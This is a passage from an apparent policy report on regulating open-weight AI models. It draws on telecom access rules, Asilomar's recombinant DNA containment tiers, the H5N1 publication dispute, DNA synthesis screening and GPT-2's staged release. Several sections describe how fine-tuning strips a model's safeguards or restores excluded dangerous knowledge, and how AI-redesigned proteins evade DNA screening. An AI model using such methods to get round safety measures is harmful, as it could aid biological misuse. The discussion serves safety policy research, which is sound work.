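The disappointing results of forced leasing are a reason for caution about making closed developers share their models with competitors, but not a reason to stop developers from publishing weights by choice. A company that trains its own model and publishes it is more like the cable companies, which paid for their own networks, than like the firms that leased someone else's.

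Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws the broader lesson that regulators should first secure fair access and then oversee its effects. Companies that control computing power or AI models would have to offer them to others on non-discriminatory terms, subject to safety and national security. Access should come first, the paper argues, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

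Releasing a model first and looking for dangers afterwards can work for hosted models, because a provider can withdraw access if a problem emerges. For weights, it would be a mistake to wait until after publication. Waiting is also not strictly necessary, since a developer can let government testers examine a model without opening it to everyone else.

Ramzanali also wants a rule against unfair discrimination, a principle he traces back at least to the Middle Ages. His first example from telecommunications is a telegraph company that promised in 1846 to serve customers in the order they came. His example from AI is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding product used Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic, which was selling its own coding product, restricted Windsurf's access after the press reported that OpenAI planned to buy the start-up. Open weights would protect a start-up from losing access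 in this way.

On safety, he would require government testing before the release of both open and closed models. Developers would have to reduce any risks the tests revealed, using methods suited to each kind of model, but the testing rules should not result in a ban on open-weight models. If testers find a serious danger that the developer cannot remove before release, the regulator faces a difficult choice between allowing publication anyway and prohibiting that particular release.

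### Safety claims and standards for weights

Developers of closed models lose business to open-weight competitors, so their warnings about open weights deserve the scrutiny that AT&T's eventually received. A commercial motive does not make a warning false, as Phonemate's answering machine showed. A court rejected AT&T's vague claim about poor-quality calls after asking who was actually affected, but a panel that included AT&T's potential competitors examined its claim about dangerous voltages and upheld it. The British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3 provided evidence like that for the voltage claim. They sell no models, and they measured a specific ability and compared it with what was already available.

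Registration also suggests an alternative to banning open weights or leaving the decision to developers. A regulator could publish tests and allow the release of any model that passed. These tests would be harder to write than those for telephones. Engineers could say what voltage was dangerous, but there is no agreement on how far a model must get in a simulated cyberattack before it is too dangerous to publish. Most people also left their telephones unmodified, whereas many users alter open-weight models, so the tests would have to include serious attempts to remove a model's safeguards and restore any abilities the developer had weakened.

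The FCC could safely make AT&T prove that a device was harmful, because telephone companies could disconnect the device if allowing it turned out to be a mistake. A regulator who approves a dangerous set of weights can order hosting companies to stop offering the model, but cannot disable private copies. For the most dangerous abilities, a regulator can therefore reasonably ask a developer for more evidence of safety before publication than the FCC asked of Carter.

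## The pause and graded safety rules for recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides and may also make the protein that the added gene encodes. When biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s, nobody knew how dangerous it was, and the surest way to find out was to do the experiments that people feared. Biologists paused some of these experiments for seven months, then allowed most to go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

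### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975 and had to turn the biologists' worries into rules.

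Such experiments soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to join two rings of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Other laboratories asked for the materials, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up.

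Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 his eleven-member committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its members asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other cells. They also asked NIH to have a committee write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

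*Time* compared the appeal with the physicists' campaign of 1939, but Berg was in a stronger position than Szilard. Berg asked people to postpone experiments, so nobody had to hide a discovery and risk losing credit for it. He also had the academy's backing, which Szilard had lacked. Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from the technique, signed the letter.

The pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim is hard to verify, but the request was modest. It covered two kinds of experiment, and scientists knew that a meeting would soon reconsider it.

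### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They disagreed about the risks. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without elaborate restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, wanted stricter conditions for work on animal viruses than the rest of his panel did. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted resuming research with bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory.

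On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and predicted that the government would want a say. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

In the final version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most of the research go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and called them interim. They also listed experiments that no laboratory should do yet, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The day after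 the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Four levels of containment

NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which roughly matched the four levels of risk in the Asilomar statement. The table combines the 1976 laboratory rules with examples from Asilomar.

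| Level | Laboratory | Experiments assigned to it at Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (minimal risk) | Ordinary laboratory with open benches | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| P2 (low risk) | Limited access during experiments; no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of airborne droplets | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals that make no known toxin |
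| P3 (moderate risk) | Controlled entry; air flows inward; all open work inside safety cabinets | Copying random fragments of DNA from mammals or birds in weakened bacteria |
| P4 (high risk) | Isolated building or area with air locks; sealed cabinets; staff shower on leaving; treatment of air and waste | Making the more virulent disease-causing bacteria resistant to further antibiotics |

The containment level assigned to an experiment reflected uncertainty as well as known danger. DNA from a mammal required stricter containment than DNA from a frog because it was more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. Once researchers had fully characterised a fragment and found nothing harmful, they could move it to a laboratory with less strict containment.

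Brenner's weakened organisms provided a separate barrier, called biological containment. Physical barriers can fail if someone is careless, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory remains relatively harmless if it escapes. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment.

The Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged that NIH was stricter than the scientists at Asilomar had been. NIH also told researchers not to release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment for the time being.

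### How NIH loosened the rules

According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the guidelines needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, and infection specialists thought it very unlikely that anyone could accidentally turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Participants at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence and largely dismissed that danger.

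Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested another of the fears. Under high containment, they put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. Opponents sued to block the study, but in March 1978 a court refused to stop it. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus.

NIH had promised to revise the rules often but had not written a procedure for doing so, so they barely changed for two and a half years. The revised version, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. It also set a procedure for further changes, which required NIH to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public.

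After that the rules loosened quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the steps. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, and let many researchers notify a local safety committee instead of NIH. It relaxed the requirements again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the whole system voluntary. The advisory committee began discussing their proposal in April 1981, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

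Many of the people who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments, which is a reason to be wary of their judgment. But Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared, even though researchers had by then worked with E. coli K-12 under light rules for a decade. The caution probably delayed the field by two or three years at most.

### Why scientists complied

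Few scientists could do this work in 1974, and they knew one another. They met at the same conferences and depended on colleagues for enzymes, viruses and bacterial strains, so anyone who held a sought-after material had some power over how others used it. Lewis, for example, persuaded NIH to ask anyone who received his hybrid viruses to sign a memorandum about the hazards, but a number of researchers failed to honour the agreement.

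Funding gave scientists a stronger reason to comply. NIH paid for most of the research and applied the guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day it announced them (NIH, 1976). An American university scientist who ignored them could lose the grant that paid for the laboratory. Other federal agencies soon required the same of the researchers they funded. These funding conditions mattered because, as Fredrickson recalled, the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were losing their hold on scientists by the spring of 1976.

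The work also had to be done in a laboratory, which an official could visit. A P3 laboratory had special ventilation and safety cabinets that the university had to buy. Graduate students and technicians worked there too, so other people would have seen a serious breach.

Scientists also feared that laws would be worse than the guidelines, and their compliance was the best argument that no law was necessary. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on DNA research in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties, and several cities considered their own restrictions.

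### What the rules left out

Private companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines. Johnson reports that most followed them anyway, and the threat of legislation was probably one reason. Two of the bills that would have covered these companies got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff was among the scientists who warned against regulation by NIH, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH both funded and regulated the research, a conflict of interest that a separate regulator would not have had.

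The public had almost no part in the early decisions. Berg made the final choice of whom to invite to Asilomar, and the 16 journalists who attended agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that scientists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing before he issued the guidelines. In December 1978 the advisory committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists, but by then scientists had already settled the basic design of the rules.

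Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that wider participation would not necessarily have stopped the research. The city's mayor wanted to halt DNA experiments at Harvard. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paused their P3 work while an eight-member citizens' board studied the question. The city council then allowed the work under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

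The Asilomar statement dealt with accidents, not weapons or the ethics of altering living things. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because a 1972 international convention already prohibited such weapons. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, was secretly running a large weapons programme. Containment protects the public from researchers' mistakes, which researchers have their own reasons to avoid. It does little to stop someone who intends harm or to address the [publication of dangerous results](), which biologists argued about decades later in the case of influenza.

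The recombinant DNA case can teach only a limited amount about open weights. Some of the danger from a published model is accidental, but the cyberattacks that worry governments most are deliberate, and an attacker will not follow a safety code.

### Tiered release of AI models

Tiered release means widening access to a model in steps, with stricter conditions for more dangerous capabilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose such a system on behalf of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They do not number their tiers, but they describe four kinds of access:

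- Anyone could download the weights of most models.
- Only researchers with verified credentials could download a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. The UK Biobank, which holds medical data on volunteers, vets researchers in a similar way.
- Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.
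- Nobody outside the developer would receive a model that it could not release safely.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to provide credible evidence that they can reduce a model's risks before they release it openly. Testers would measure what the model can do in specific threat scenarios against thresholds developed by government AI institutes and by experts in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could present the results as a safety case, which sets out a precise safety claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. The evidence would also have to cover altered copies of the model. They cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change.

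These tiers do not specify where the thresholds should lie or how much evidence would justify wider access. The biologists at Asilomar also knew little about the risks, but they named experiments for each level of containment, so a researcher could look up which kind of laboratory to use. A developer could not yet use these tiers to look up how much access to allow to a model.

Developers' behaviour in July 2025 shows why common thresholds would matter. Anthropic had put extra protections on its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was as dangerous. But nobody outside the companies could check whether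 it was, because Anthropic had not disclosed its exact tests and thresholds.

Meta had a safety framework but released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against it. Mistral had published only a system for moderating what users type. OpenAI promised to test its planned open-weight model under its framework, then delayed the release, citing safety. It released the model that August, after fine-tuning a copy to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

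AI companies have less reason to cooperate than the biologists had. Their community is small, because few organisations can train a leading model, but its members are commercial rivals in several countries, and most do not depend on a public agency for money. They need large data centres to train their models, but people who later download a model do not need such facilities.

### The step that NIH never had to take back

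NIH could reverse its containment decisions. It had already tightened the rules once, when its 1976 guidelines replaced the looser ones from Asilomar. If someone had discovered in 1982 that K-12 could cause disease after all, NIH could have moved the experiments back to stricter laboratories and told researchers to destroy their cultures. Some harm might already have occurred, but officials would have known which institutions to contact.

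The irreversible event in biology would have been the escape of an organism that could multiply outside the lab. Containment was meant to prevent that while researchers learned more. Publishing weights is therefore more like deliberately releasing an organism into the environment, which NIH at first prohibited altogether, than like moving an experiment from P3 to P2 containment.

Some of the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose are easier to reverse than others. A developer can close a sandbox or a hosted service, but verified downloads are riskier because each recipient holds a complete copy. If a developer gives the weights to 200 approved researchers, each with an independent one per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on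 public file-sharing networks within about a week. A developer should therefore have most of its evidence before it allows the first outside download, even if it intends to wait before publishing.

Gathering that evidence is harder than it was for K-12. Thousands of experiments used the same strain, so researchers could learn a good deal from strict laboratories about what would happen in ordinary ones. Each new AI model is different, so a safe record for the last one is only partial evidence about the next. Months of trouble-free use through a hosted service can also mislead, because the developer's safeguards and monitoring partly explain the good record. Testers need to work on altered copies of the weights in a secure environment, and even then they cannot try techniques that nobody has invented yet.

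Developers currently leave little time for this. NIH had to give 30 days' notice before its committee even discussed a change to the rules, whereas Moonshot planned only 11 days between opening the hosted version of Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. A longer interval would let outside testers do more and give defenders time to repair flaws the model can find. But the developer would lose customers if a rival published a similar model first. Biologists largely avoided this problem in 1974 because their leading competitors had agreed to stop at the same time.

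## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 flu experiments

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted papers on the work to *Science* and *Nature*. The containment rules that followed Asilomar covered how to do such experiments safely, but not whether to publish the results. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then reversed its advice a few months later. Since then, governments have mostly tried to intervene before publication, when a scientist applies for funding, or after it, when someone orders DNA.

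### The request to withhold details

H5N1 had killed huge numbers of birds but rarely infected people, and it did not pass easily between them. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them (59 per cent) fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that the virologist Peter Palese thought the true rate was lower because hospitals saw only the severe cases, while other researchers defended a range of 30 to 80 per cent. Even a 30 per cent fatality rate would be catastrophic in a virus that spread like ordinary flu.

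Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Both teams had NIH funding and used ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before either paper was published. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and alarming headlines followed.

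The journals' editors and US officials turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on biological research open to misuse. The board could not give the journals orders. It also had no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission, as *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out. In December 2011 its members unanimously recommended that the journals remove the information needed to repeat the experiments. They thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits for science and public health, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The papers would still report that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, because health officials needed that warning.

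### Why nobody built the list of approved readers

According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the board wanted authorised researchers to receive the complete papers. Someone therefore had to decide who qualified, and laboratories in the countries where H5N1 was circulating had an obvious claim. Sending the complete papers abroad to a restricted group might also have required export licences, because the export-control exclusion for published material covers only what anyone can read.

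Nobody solved these problems in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a group of mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to share the missing parts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) described a still "pressing need" for a way to give controlled access to sensitive research. Breit's committee had circulated secret fission papers in 1940, but only among a small group of physicists in one country. In 2012 the scientists with the best reason to read the details lived all over the world, and many worked for governments that had no obligation to the United States to keep them secret.

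In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

### Twelve votes to six

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Both authors had revised their papers and explained them in person, and officials gave the members a classified briefing. The board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper, once he had clarified several scientific points.

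The majority thought that nobody could use the revised papers to cause harm in the near future, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that Fouchier's virus seemed as pathogenic as the natural strain it came from. The two sides disagreed about a fact as well as how much risk to accept. Rowe and Martin had used mice to test one of the fears about recombinant DNA, but nobody could test whether a ferret-adapted flu virus would spread among people.

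Flu monitoring depends on governments sharing what they find, and the majority also worried that other countries might share less if the United States appeared to be holding back health information. But even the majority wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would allow someone to build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne.

NIH Director Francis Collins accepted the NSABB's new advice on 19 April 2012 (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

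### The case for publishing and the case against

Supporters of publication hoped that laboratories would look for the same mutations in samples from birds, pigs and people, and that governments would use the results to choose vaccine strains and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. The six dissenters doubted that this would happen soon. Wild viruses might evolve along a different path, and looking for the laboratory mutations could then distract from more important ones. Surveillance was also too slow to detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread.

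Opponents of publication feared deliberate misuse most, but they also feared accidents, because the virus could escape from any laboratory that repeated the experiments. Removing details from the papers would have reduced both risks, but probably not for long. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, using techniques that the board called well known, so a third could presumably do the same.

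The board's members blamed part of the difficulty on timing. They wrote that institutions should identify dangerous research early, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. By the time the board saw these papers, the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his result at a conference, and the researchers had earned credit that they would lose if the journals refused to publish. Reviewers at an earlier stage could have asked whether a safer experiment would answer the same question.

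No one is known to have used the papers to cause harm. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because very few people had both the skill to use them and the wish to start a pandemic.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate surprised the Dutch government, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. Officials in The Hague saw an export licence as their only means of control. European rules require a licence to send certain dual-use technology, including technology related to dangerous pathogens, out of the European Union, and *Science* is an American journal. The rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier thought this exemption covered his work. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a report from CIDRAP, the University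 of Minnesota's infectious disease news service.

He soon applied under protest. Publishing without a licence could have brought him up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012, after the American board changed its advice.

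Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists do not need such licences. On 20 September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. The judges held that they should interpret exceptions to the export rules strictly, and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work counts as basic research (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015, but only on the procedural ground that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for and received his licence. As with Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption, the courts never settled whether the government could demand a licence before publication.

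A refusal would have had limited effect because Dutch officials had no power over Kawaoka, whose paper on a similar virus appeared a month before Fouchier's.

### Review moves to the funding decision

In March 2012 the US government began reviewing proposals for federally funded research that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and could lead to any of seven worrying outcomes, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Had this policy existed earlier, the government would have reviewed Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments before they started. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, added stricter criteria for H5N1 research in 2013.

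In 2014 staff at American government laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These accidents made it easier to imagine a leak of a virus that researchers had made more dangerous, although none of them involved such a virus. That October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

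HHS lifted its pause in December 2017, when it set up a review above the agency that wanted to fund the work. The reviewers considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method existed, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein, who has worked on these policies for years, calls the last criterion the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a virus is unlikely ever to arise outside the laboratory, creating it adds a risk in order to study a threat that would not otherwise exist. Epstein finds it hard to explain why the Biden administration left the principle out of its broader 2024 policy.

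Under the 2017 system, HHS reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Some of them may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. If that doesn't explain the gap, most of the relevant research escaped review. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

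Review is difficult partly because reviewers have to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Some virologists objected that if they could predict the result, they would not need the experiment. But waiting for the result would defeat the purpose of the review, so the 2024 policy relied on what experts would expect to happen with a "non-trivial likelihood". An AI developer has a similar difficulty before training a model, though it can test the finished model before publishing the weights.

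### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave his science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, which is why earlier policies had avoided the term. The deadline passed without a new policy, and by September critics of the research feared the administration would never impose meaningful limits (Reason, 2025).

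The United States Government issued the policy on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. A single independent body reviews projects that might fall into this category and should normally answer within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

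Scientists objected that the definitions were too vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported tighter controls, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that stopping whole categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. According to a 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu, forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. There would be no record of any accident that the suspensions prevented.

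It is too early to judge the new system. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Like every earlier version, the system does not cover researchers who work only with private money. The government promised to explore rules for them, which would need action by Congress or new regulations. The policy only suggests that journals consider reviewing such papers more strictly, so editors would face much the same decision about publication as in 2011.

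### Screening DNA orders

Making a virus from a published genetic sequence requires physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Such screening gives governments a way to limit misuse even after a paper is public.

Concern about orders for synthetic DNA goes back to 2002, when researchers used it to make poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies voluntarily began using screening software a few years later. Voluntary screening proved easy to evade. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a test, run with the FBI's approval, in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for pieces of the extinct 1918 flu virus.

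The White House made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, but in May 2025 Trump ordered the rules revised. A new national policy followed on 5 November 2026. According to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's bulletin for its researchers, those with NIH funding must buy only from suppliers that comply with the policy, starting on 13 July 2027 for synthetic DNA and on 11 October 2027 for machines that make DNA in the laboratory.

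*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* that biosecurity experts generally welcomed the policy but found several gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted that suppliers need not screen the shortest sequences and that a buyer could divide an order among several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules do not cover DNA-making machines already in use, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering new DNA. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has little time and no assured budget for the work.

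The policy also covers only federally funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend it to everyone using existing legislative text. Esvelt hopes suppliers will find it simpler to screen all their customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers.

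*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Partial coverage protects less than these percentages suggest, because a determined buyer needs to find only one careless supplier. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep buyers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

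AI has made DNA screening harder. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs often missed the corresponding DNA. Updated versions of the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The programs' makers could update them because they still controlled the software, whereas the design tools were already public.

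### The staged release of GPT-2

By then, AI developers had tried a cautious form of publication. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published the weights of only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In its announcement, OpenAI cited biotechnology and computer security as fields that had long debated how to publish results that others could misuse.

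OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay gave outside researchers time to study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. It did not give OpenAI control over the technology, since in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

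Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. But the delay did little harm, and OpenAI could have stopped after any stage if the evidence had been worse. It could not learn from the smaller versions how people would use the full one. Staged publication of weights did not become the industry's usual practice. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its much larger successor, only as a hosted service in 2020, and published no more language model weights until August 2025.

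### Viruses left out of biological models

Biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners published in February 2025, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers released the weights, code and training data, but first removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They reported that the model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. In 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale similarly removed viruses and other worrying sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

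Like the board's first advice on the H5N1 papers, leaving these genomes out of the training data lets scientists publish most of their work without the riskiest part. The developers also act earlier, before training, so the model never acquires the ability and has no refusals for users to remove. But the missing genomes are still in public databases, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on them.

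Researchers have started to measure how far fine-tuning can restore knowledge that was excluded from a model's training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans made it better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen. The model did only slightly better than chance on a harder test, recognising mutations that help a virus escape immunity. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning could sometimes restore excluded knowledge quickly, and that some relevant information was present in the model before any fine-tuning, presumably because viruses share biological patterns with the organisms that remained in the data. Neither study showed that anyone could use such a model to make a working virus, which would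 also take laboratory skill and materials.

Results for language models are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with about seven billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities, and they resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Leaving data out therefore seems to make misuse harder without preventing it, and the benefit depends on how easily an attacker can obtain the omitted text.

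Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict the data itself. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged that no existing AI tool could design a new virus from scratch, and that a shortage of suitable data was one of the main reasons. In February 2026 a group that included Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*, modelled on the graded safety levels for laboratories. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to data that could teach a model how genetic changes make a virus more dangerous to people, for example by helping it spread. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues published in August 2026, also treats data governance as part of prevention, alongside DNA screening.

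Restricting new data avoids the main weakness of Evo 2's approach, because an attacker could not download what the developers had left out. It does not protect data that is already public. It also requires a trusted way to decide who may see sensitive results, which nobody managed to build in 2012. Building one is more feasible for a permanent database, such as UK Biobank, than for two papers awaiting publication. But a model trained on restricted data would need restrictions of its own, since publishing its weights would give everyone much of the restricted information.

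The July 2026 policy on pathogen research imposes no such tiers. It allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity on the government's list of concern takes part. The funding ban applies only when a researcher proposes to make a computer-designed agent.

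## US policy on AI model weights, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on open-weight models. Over the next three years American officials considered restricting the publication of weights, wrote an export rule that covered only unpublished weights, and abandoned it before companies had to comply. They then used export law to shut down two hosted models, but none of these actions stopped anyone from publishing weights.

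### The three options before NTIA

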